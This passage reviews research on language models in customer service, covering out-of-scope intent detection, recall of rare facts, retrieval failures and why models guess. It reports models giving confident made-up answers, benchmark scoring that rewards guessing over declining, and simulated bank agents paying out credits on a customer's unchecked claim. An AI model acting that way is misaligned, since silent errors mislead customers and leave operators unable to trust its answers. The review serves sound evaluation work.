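The BERT figures are close to the best the classifier could do on in-scope messages, because its threshold was so low that it almost never declined. Mistral 7B still matched more of them to the right intent, and its lead was larger for the two bots with fewer examples per intent. Three bots are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if pretraining makes up for missing examples. However, Mistral 7B also wrongly matched more than half of the out-of-scope messages to an intent for every bot, so these results give some support to both sides of the debate.

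The stronger models of 2024 did better but still missed many out-of-scope messages. Averaged over six datasets, Mistral Large detected 64% of them and Claude 3 Haiku 60%. SetFit, a small trained classifier, detected 38%, or 49% when its training included artificial out-of-scope messages. Results varied widely by dataset. For the gaming bot, SetFit without the artificial training messages detected 80%, more than any language model. On questions from a shopping forum, no language model detected more than 27%, and SetFit detected none.

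The forum questions also tested how well the systems handle customers who write differently from the training examples, which all came from a shopping assistant. Claude 3 Haiku's overall F1 score fell from 0.72 on the shopping assistant data to 0.62 on the forum questions, a smaller drop than SetFit's, which went from 0.62 to 0.46.

Arora and colleagues then investigated why language models miss out-of-scope requests. They wrote 20 narrow intents about shopping for laptops, such as asking for laptops within a budget or for ones that can arrive within a week. They merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and gave each system one to five intents at a time. Out-of-scope detection got worse as the intents became broader and more numerous, and it fell much more for the language models than for SetFit. With broader intents, the language models mainly became worse at rejecting out-of-scope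 requests, while they recognised in-scope requests about as well as before.

A broad label probably makes it easier for a model to treat a request as a match. "Help with a delivery" could be read to cover Mr Hale's parcel, even if the only action available under that label is to book a neighbour. A company that wants a language model to decline such requests may therefore do better with narrow intents. The experiment stopped at five intents and used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how the effect grows with hundreds of intents. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 86% of out-of-scope messages with 150 intents to choose from.

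### Do newer models do better?

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models for Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. One task had 762 customer messages, of which 144 matched none of the available intents. The table shows some of the language models.

| Model | Right intent, when there was one | Out-of-scope detected |
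|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 77% | 1% |

Among the first five models, those that recognised more of the listed intents detected fewer of the out-of-scope messages. Designers of older bots make a similar trade-off by setting a threshold, but here the choice of model determines the balance. At least 102 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 161 errors were false matches on out-of-scope messages, compared with 22 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 106 errors.

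The 29% for Claude Haiku 5.5 is much lower than the 86% that Rodrigues and Vas measured for Claude Haiku 4.5. The messages and instructions were different, so the newer model is not necessarily worse. But a company can't assume that a high detection rate will carry over to another model or another list of intents.

Laskar and colleagues also tested decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of text. These probabilities again give designers a score to compare with a threshold, and most of the models' confident answers were right. However, JEV, one of these models, gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 14 wrong answers on the intent task. The errors matter for rare requests because in 12 of them JEV assigned an intent to an out-of-scope message.

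The messages in that task were synthetic, and the study included no classifier trained on the company's own data. The models also differed widely on a second task, which used real conversations from Dialpad's records. They had to pick which of three articles answered a customer's question, or indicate that none did. In the 180 conversations where none did, Qwen 3.8 27B was correct 77% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 34% and GPT-5.6 Luna 28%.

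The best recent comparison of large language models with trained classifiers on real messages is *From Synthetic to Native* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted customer queries from the parcel company J&T Express into 17 intents, a few common and many rare. Three large language models, given a few examples in their prompts, classified 91–92% of the queries correctly. Small models trained on the queries scored between 91% and 94%. The most accurate was Gemma 3 1B, itself a small language model.

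J&T Express has been moving its live system from BERT-style classifiers to Gemma models like this one. Companies can therefore train a small language model on their own list instead of choosing between an old classifier and a large general model. Pretraining helps such a model handle queries that its training examples don't cover. The team trained the Gemma model only on English, Spanish and Arabic, and it still classified 93% of Chinese queries correctly, compared with 65% for an early multilingual version of BERT.

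To measure how much clean test messages raise a system's score, the team also compared queries written by customers with machine-translated ones in the same languages. Most systems scored a few points higher on the translations, partly because the team had chosen easier queries to translate. Even the customers' own queries were cleaner than live traffic, because the team had removed malformed ones and any without a clear intent. Those are the messages most likely to produce a false match, so the 94% figure doesn't show how the system handles them.

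Other recent results on trained classifiers and language models point in different directions:

- *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a BERT classifier with 4,283 training messages got 97% right on a set of assistant commands. An open language model with 20 billion parameters got 69% without examples and about 79% with four per intent.
- Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, compared trained classifiers, decision models and open language models on several tasks, including CLINC150. A trained classifier was the most accurate wherever labelled data existed, according to the summary by Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*.
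- Weisser and Lukassen also describe a 2026 study of calls to a telecom provider. GPT-4, without examples, recognised customers who wanted to leave with an F1 score of 0.95, against 0.91 for the classifier the provider was using. The test had only 28 such customers, so a single call could change either score noticeably.

Weisser and Lukassen cite an estimate that a trained model needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a language model working from instructions alone. Common intents reach that number quickly, but rare ones may never reach it. This would explain why trained classifiers win most tests with plentiful data but still do poorly on rare intents. The same reasoning underlies systems that send only uncertain messages to a larger model, such as the one in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025).

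### Do users get more done?

For *Conversational Assistants in Knowledge-Intensive Contexts*, Kernan Freire, Wang and Niforatos (2024) built two assistants for factory workers with the same functions and information. One was an intent-based bot made with Rasa's software, and the other used GPT-3.5 and looked up passages in the factory's documents. About 50 students each used one of them for eight tasks, such as finding filling settings for a product or getting help with a foaming machine.

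The typical user of the language model completed all eight tasks, and the typical user of the intent-based bot completed seven. Users also rated the language model easier to use, with 60 points out of 100 against 45. Users of the intent-based bot complained about having to rephrase their requests, and it was hard to recover once a conversation had gone wrong. The difference in time was small enough to be due to chance.

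The comparison has weaknesses. The intent-based group took part in August 2022 and the other group in November 2023, after ChatGPT had made many students familiar with this kind of assistant. Both assistants also had the functions and information needed for all eight tasks, so none of the requests was out of scope.

Kernan Freire and colleagues note that misunderstandings by an intent-based system are usually obvious to its users, whereas a language model can invent a plausible answer. One participant called the language model reliable and added, "Whatever instructions it gives me, I understood them well and believed it." The participants did not have to act on the model's instructions, and the study did not measure whether those instructions were correct.

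## Does more pretraining close the gap between common and rare facts?

More pretraining has narrowed the gap between common and rare public facts without closing it, and it can't supply a company's private rules. Both limits matter in customer service, because a model may understand a request perfectly and still not know the answer. For example, a current model will easily understand a question about how another country's postal service treats mail for someone who has died, but whether it gives the right rule depends on whether it learned the rule in training and can recall it when a customer asks.

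### Why larger models once looked like a hopeless remedy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a question. They counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

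Two checks suggest that rare questions are not inherently harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many documents the first time. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The second model trained on about 30% less text overall, which may explain a little of the drop.

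On questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose very slowly, almost in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. At that rate, a BLOOM model would have needed more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people, several million times as many as the largest one had. (The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion, which is still thousands of times as many.) Collecting more text looked no more promising, because the large web collections that developers use cover the same facts in much the same proportions.

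### Facts that a model has learned but can't retrieve

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting like the one where it learned it. One fact they test is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In one task, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue the text. In another, it receives nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task.

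The test for knowing a fact is harder. The model must answer four differently worded questions without the article, two asking for the bassist and two for the band. It answers each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers must be right. Recall is the share of encoded facts that the model knows.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. They also tested each model with and without "thinking", which means generating intermediate text before answering. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time. Multiplying encoding by recall gives the share of all facts that the model both encodes and recalls, which is closer to what a user would notice.

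| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| **Known without thinking** | **84.2%** | **59.8%** | **24.4** |
| Recalled with thinking available, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |
| **Known with thinking available** | **95.4%** | **78.8%** | **16.6** |

Most of the gap comes from recall. Encoding every rare fact without improving recall would have raised the share of rare facts the model got right from 60% to 63%. Recalling rare facts as reliably as popular ones would have raised it to 80%.

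Thinking cuts the gap by about a third, but it also reduces errors on popular facts. Without thinking, the model fails on 40% of rare facts and 16% of popular ones, a ratio of about 2.5. With thinking, it fails on 21% and 5%, a ratio of more than four. A user will therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be about rare facts.

These figures don't directly measure a bot's accuracy. A customer usually asks one question in one phrasing, so the model would succeed more often than on a test that requires four right answers. But the rows for thinking count a fact as known if the model knows it in either mode, which slightly overstates what the model would know with thinking always on.

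When models failed in this test, they also nearly always gave a wrong answer without any warning. Fewer than 5% of responses were only partly right, impossible to verify or not an answer at all. Instructions to give only a short answer encouraged these unflagged errors.

### What thinking can recover

Thinking helps models recall these facts, which is surprising because none of them requires reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The models therefore seem to retrieve stored facts rather than work them out.

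*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations, based on experiments. The extra tokens, whatever they are, give the model more computation before it answers, and the related facts it generates along the way make the right answer easier to retrieve. But when the model invents a false related fact, its final answer is more likely to be false too.

The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. Thinking reduced that difference from 9 points to 2. Customers probably ask many reversed questions, because a manual names a part and then explains what it does, while a customer describes what the part does and asks for its name. Reversed questions were no harder when models could choose from four options, so models can often recognise an answer that they fail to produce.

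The way the software picks each token may also contribute to the gap. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems discard all but the most likely next tokens to keep text coherent. For a rare fact, the discarded tokens may include the right one.

### Beyond Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues conclude that better recall may now matter more than larger models. That holds for the facts they tested, but those came from Wikipedia, where even an unpopular page is prominent compared with most of the web. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The hardest level includes the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited computer scientists. The best models answered about 22–28% of the questions at that level correctly, probably with some lucky guesses.

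The low score results partly from how Li sorted the questions. Li grouped them by which models could answer them, and the hardest level contains the ones Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong. The test therefore shows that strong models still lack many obscure facts, but it does not measure what share of all obscure facts they lack.

Across open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raises scores by about 30 percentage points at the middle level of obscurity but only about 2 at the hardest. Larger models therefore learn more of the moderately obscure facts, but the most obscure ones remain nearly as hard to learn as Kandpal and colleagues feared. Thinking doesn't help at the hardest level either, which suggests that the models mostly haven't stored those facts.

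Even with better training methods, models still need more parameters to know more facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear sign that newer models knew more facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. A company that chooses a small model because it handles conversations as well as last year's large one may therefore not notice that it knows fewer rare facts.

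Larger models still fail to recall some of the facts they have encoded. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the share it had encoded and could not recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had encoded many more facts.

### Answers that are true but incomplete

Most tests of factual knowledge accept one answer per question. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions for which reputable sources give different answers. They took the questions from web documents that the usual quality filters would remove from training data. One question is when Mother Teresa was born. Some sources give 26 August 1910 and others 27 August, the day of her baptism. The researchers told each model to state every answer it could recall,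 note any disagreement, and say so if it didn't know.

| Model | All verified answers | Only some of them | None, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |

Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, failed on 2% or 48% of these questions, depending on the scoring. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model gave partial answers to most of the questions that the smaller one failed.

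A partial answer is hard to notice because everything in it is true and nothing in it points to what is missing. For example, the foreign postal service might return ordinary letters for a dead recipient to the sender but hold registered mail for the heirs (an invented rule). If a model answers only that the mail goes back to the sender, a customer who checks will find a page that confirms it. A reviewer will also mark the answer correct if the reference answer omits the exception. But if the customer's letter was registered, the answer is a silent failure.

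Some omissions in this test are less serious because some of the verified answers are probably reporting errors. When sources give two release dates for the same video game, for example, one is probably wrong, and a customer loses little if the model leaves it out. Omissions matter when the right answer depends on the customer's circumstances or has changed over time. On average, models gave all the answers only 18% of the time when the answer had changed over time, compared with 31% when the sources differed in scope or definition.

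The models did worst on consumer products and services, the subject closest to customer service. On average, they gave every verified answer to 6% of those questions and some of the answers to 62%. For example, sources disagree on whether a phone called the Freedom 251 cost about $4 or $7, and none of the 32 models gave both prices.

More text about a subject helps only if it covers the part the model tends to omit. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each answer. When the more common answer had more support, models failed completely less often but gave partial answers more often. When the less common answer had more support, models gave complete answers more often. These are correlations, and the collection only approximates each model's training data, but the results suggest that simply adding more web text won't get models to include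 the less common answers.

### What company documents can and cannot fix

Companies use retrieval to give a model private rules, such as the parcel company's rule on parcels worth more than €500. Software searches their documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

Retrieval also helps with rare public facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy improved most on the rarest facts, which the models then answered slightly more accurately than common ones. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, even though it found the right paragraph somewhat less often for them.

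Applying a company's rules is harder than finding a fact in a paragraph. In the simulated bank of *τ-Knowledge*, a task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls on average. It counts as complete only if the bank's records are exactly right at the end. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes this dependence on private documents as typical of real deployments. The table shows how Shi and colleagues varied what the agents received.

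| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in its input | about 12% (best model) |
| A way to search the documents | 26% (best model) |
| Only the documents the task required | 40% (best model) |

An agent would score almost exactly this 2% by completing only the two tasks, out of 97, that check whether it invents information. General knowledge therefore helped very little on the others. Searching helped far more than giving the model all the documents at once, presumably because the irrelevant ones interfered.

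Even with exactly the right documents, the best agent failed on 60% of tasks. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and get a higher credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is open. Many agents followed the customer's order and filed the dispute first. In another, the customer claims the bank has approved all the disputes, and many agents paid out the credits without checking, although the bank's system had just shown a dispute as still under review. The models date from late 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but these mistakes show why finding the right document isn't enough. The completion rates also don't show how many failures were silent, since an agent could have told the customer it was stuck.

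Retrieval can also supply the wrong material, or nothing useful:

- **The documents are out of date.** In *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), systems succeeded in about 91% of runs under normal conditions and in none of 4,320 runs when the search index lacked the current policy.
- **The model copies a detail wrongly.** *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) traced 19% of errors to passages that the search had missed and 53% to inexact copying of details such as commands and version numbers. The models were small, and larger ones may copy more reliably.
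- **The documents don't mention the subject.** *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised none.
- **The documents contradict each other.** In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction and declined to answer, while many other models relied on a single source.

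A company can tell the model to answer only from the company's documents. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with this instruction declined to answer all 147 times it was given off-topic passages. But with ordinary search results, it scored about six points lower than when it had no documents and could use what it learned in training. For example, when the search missed, it replied that it didn't have enough information to name a well-known football player's team, although it answered correctly without documents. The instruction may still make sense for private rules, which the model didn't learn in training.

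*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. According to a summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling such models to decline to answer works well when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. An outdated company policy is misleading in this way because it looks like a proper answer to the customer's question.

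### Which kinds of rareness does pretraining reduce?

Pretraining clearly helps models handle rare wording, at least where a company has few examples to train a classifier on. It also helps with rare public facts, although models still can't recall the most obscure ones and give incomplete answers about many others. With a rare task, it helps the model work out what the customer wants and which tools might help, but it can't provide a missing tool.

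More pretraining does not make private rules any less rare. A model that lacks a company's rule can fall back on what most companies do and wrongly freeze the card of the customer who lost a wallet. More pretraining may make such mistakes harder to spot, because a model that has learned more about ordinary business practice is likely to give a more convincing wrong answer.

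## Why do language models answer when they should decline?

Language models answer questions they should decline partly because pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge but makes them good at producing a plausible answer to almost anything. Another cause is that developers then train and test them in ways that have mostly rewarded a guess over "I don't know". The gaps are hard to close, but guessing has turned out to be easier to change, and current models differ widely in how often they guess.

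### Why pretraining leads to errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model can spell a word it has seldom seen, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

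Birthdays that appear only once are in the model's training text, but they can be used to estimate how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads birthday statements in random order, and one in five so far concerns a person mentioned only once. New people are still turning up often, and about one in five of the next statements will concern somebody new. A model trained on the same text has no information about that person's birthday, so if it states a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

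The exact result has some correction terms. Let N be the number of training examples and r the share of them whose fact appears only once. For birthdays, each with 364 possible wrong answers, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples and r = 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, leaving a floor of about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the floor drops to about 8% minus δ. The result also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it.

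The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. It is the difference between the sum of all the model's answer probabilities above 1 in 364 and how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large and it would be useless at predicting text. The floor therefore applies only to a base model, one fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable after pretraining. For example, a program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up.

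A company's private rules never appear in the training text, but unlike birthdays they follow patterns, because companies in the same business tend to have similar rules. A guess about whether a parcel company returns expensive parcels to the depot might be right half the time, far more often than a guess at someone's birthday.

### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and feedback about its answers, and they could use this stage to teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing instead. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday scores higher on average, by 1/365 of a point. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer with invented details.

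They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test's instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a model would score 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

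Suppose a model takes a test with 100 questions and accurately estimates the chance that each of its answers is correct. The chance is 95% for 60 questions, 60% for 20 and 10% for the other 20. The table compares three ways the model could respond.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Score with penalty 3 (t = 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
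| Answers everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | **71** | 42 | −16 |
| Answers if more than 50% sure | 69 | 11 | 20 | 69 | **58** | 36 |
| Answers if more than 75% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | **48** |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, but the share of its failures that are silent (s) falls from 100% to 35% and then to 7%. Without a penalty, the version that never declines scores highest.

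This is the same rule as for an intent classifier's threshold. If k is again the harm of a silent failure relative to an admitted one, setting t to 1 − 1/k makes the penalty k − 1. A company that considers a wrong answer four times as bad as "I don't know" should therefore want a model that does well at t = 75%.

Kalai and colleagues would rather change the popular tests than add new ones for made-up answers, because guessing would still score better than declining on most of the others. Letting a model search documents doesn't remove the problem, since guessing still scores better when the search fails. Their case against grading that rewards guessing rests on reasoning about incentives. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, so other evidence is needed to show how much grading matters in practice.

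### What happened as models grew

The best-known evidence that models came to guess more comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models. There were five tasks:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits,
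- solving anagrams,
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another,
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level, and
- transforming information, such as rescheduling an agenda.

Each question came in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Software marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. "Avoidant" covers refusals, excuses and text that isn't an answer. Zhou and colleagues calculated i/(a + i), the share of incorrect answers (i) among those that were avoidant (a) or incorrect, which is close to s.

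Larger models and those with more training after pretraining gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Incorrect answers replaced much of the avoidance. Correct and incorrect answers can both increase. If a hypothetical model goes from 20 correct, 30 incorrect and 50 avoidant answers to 50, 45 and 5, its users get more than twice as many correct answers, but also 15 more incorrect ones. The incorrect share of all answers that aren't correct, i/(a + i), rises from 38% to 90%.

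Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models from the LLaMA and BLOOM families to separate the effect of later training from that of scale. Both models in a pair had the same pretraining, but only one had been trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. The models with later training avoided far fewer questions and gave far more incorrect answers. Among base models, those trained with more computing power gave more correct answers but also considerably more incorrect ones, and i/(a + i), the share of failures that were incorrect answers rather than avoidance, rose. Zhou and colleagues note that developers had usually penalised hesitant answers in later training, which fits the argument about incentives.

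However, the base models' avoidance was not much of a virtue, because it mostly consisted of text that nobody could read as an answer. Later models more often said that they didn't know, although this improvement was inconsistent. So scale and later training mainly put plausible errors in place of nonsense that a customer would have noticed, and only sometimes in place of an honest admission of ignorance.

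Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found the same change within pretraining. They had models from the Pythia family complete lists such as 25 manga drawn by an artist who doesn't exist. The family's eight sizes all learned from the same text in the same way. None of the models declined. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their entries, while the larger ones invented more than 30%.

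They also tested versions of one Pythia model saved at different points in pretraining, this time on lists with real answers. Early versions mostly repeated items, while later ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Training to follow instructions pushed most models further in the same direction. The main exception, Llama 3 70B, more often stopped early or changed the subject. Asking for 25 items makes invention more likely, but the models can still be compared because they all got the same request.

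### Two studies with people

Zhou and colleagues also ran two studies with people, mostly non-experts recruited online. In the first, participants judged how hard the questions were and tried to answer them. The researchers used the results to choose a measure of difficulty for most of the tasks and to place all five on a single 0-to-100 scale of how likely an average person is to fail. In the geography task, questions got harder as the cities became less well known, so this task is the closest of the five to the long tail.

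Models made more errors on the questions people found hard, but they rarely declined those questions more often. The last three GPT models did tend to decline harder questions more often on geography, anagrams and science, but the tendency was weak. Users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions either. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task.

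In the second study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people find hard. Such mistakes were uncommon only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. A customer who asks about an unfamiliar company rule could similarly accept a wrong answer, though they may discover the mistake later.

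These results come from models that are now more than three years old. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and warned that these might behave differently. They also gave the tested models no general instructions, whereas a company can tell its bot when to decline.

### Do newer models still make things up?

Newer models still make things up, but size no longer predicts well which of them do it most. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Any answer that treats the thing as real is made up.

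The table shows how often some of the models gave such an answer. Each figure is an average of the published rates for invented terms and for invented events, works and places.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 17% | 8% |
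| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 37% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8% | 36% | 21% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of made-up answers fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 billion. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one, but it was also a later version, so its size may not be the reason. The largest difference was between two models of similar size. Gemma 3 made things up almost five times as often as Gemma 2. A newer Gemini Flash model also did worse than the one before it.

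Many models recognised that a thing didn't exist when asked directly, but explained it when the question took its existence for granted. Customers usually ask the second kind of question. Someone who misremembers the name of a delivery option will ask how much it costs, not whether the company offers it.

Invented things are a useful test only if models treat them like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared the two across eight models, four questions and two sets of names. The rate at which a model declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with its rate for rare real things (0.78), but only weakly with its rate for common ones (0.31). The models that declined most often for invented things also tended to decline more often for real ones, so some of their apparent honesty was general caution.

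A response that declines to answer can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found false or invented claims in 11, usually about something related. A model might say that it doesn't know about a certain train crash and then describe another that never happened.

Tests of reasoning gave mixed results. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, explained 55% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one, counting only responses that it finished. More reasoning helped this model, but even the lower rate is higher than that of most of the ordinary models. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chat products with web search often declined because the search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare things that do exist, since it may find a page or two that the model then misuses.

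### Questions without an answer

A question can also lack an answer because the customer left something out. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 maths problems with an answer and 2,600 without one. An invented example of the second kind is "A parcel contains five books and some pens. How many items are in it?" To be marked right on such a problem, a model had to reply that it couldn't give an answer.

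Wrong answers sometimes came with a warning. Lachenmaier and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find responses that gave a number or formula but also mentioned the problem with the question. The last column of the table combines their figures to estimate how often each model gave a wrong answer without such a warning.

| Model | Right, when there was an answer | Right, when there was none | Wrong answers with a warning | Wrong without a warning, share of all unanswerable problems |
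|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 60% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 70% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 53% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 47% | 32% |

Phi-4 recognised the most unanswerable problems, but Claude gave the fewest wrong answers without a warning. Counting only right and wrong answers would have reversed their ranking.

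The figures in the third column are probably too low. The instructions asked for a final answer in a box, which encourages a model to give one. Lachenmaier and colleagues also counted a formula such as "x + 5" as wrong, although the creators of the problems had accepted it. Their classifier for warnings was right only 75% of the time, so the figures in the last column are rough. None of these models is among the current best. Still, the gap between the second and third columns is too large for these flaws to explain, and it shows that being good at a subject doesn't make a model good at noticing when a question has no answer.

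They also asked the models "Are you sure?", as a doubtful customer might. GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly repeated their wrong answers. DeepSeek corrected about half of its wrong answers to unanswerable problems, but it kept its right answers to ordinary problems only 57% of the time. A bot's response to a challenge may therefore depend more on which model it runs on than on whether its first answer was right.

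### Errors in long answers

Larger models might also make more errors as a response gets longer. Chakrabarti (2026) argues that they do in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, based on checks of individual claims in long factual answers from 11 models. For each model, Chakrabarti estimated the share of false or unsupported claims at the start of a response and the relative increase by the end. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen 3 on one of three tests, with the rate at the end calculated from the other two figures.

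| Qwen 3 model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The relative increase in unsupported claims from the start to the end of a response is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model still makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of a response than the smallest makes at the start. Over whole responses, the share of supported claims rises from 37% for the smallest model to 75% for the biggest. It also mostly rises with size on the other two tests, although Qwen 3 32B does slightly worse there than the 14B model. The title therefore overstates the case, since larger models are mostly more reliable overall but get worse faster within a response.

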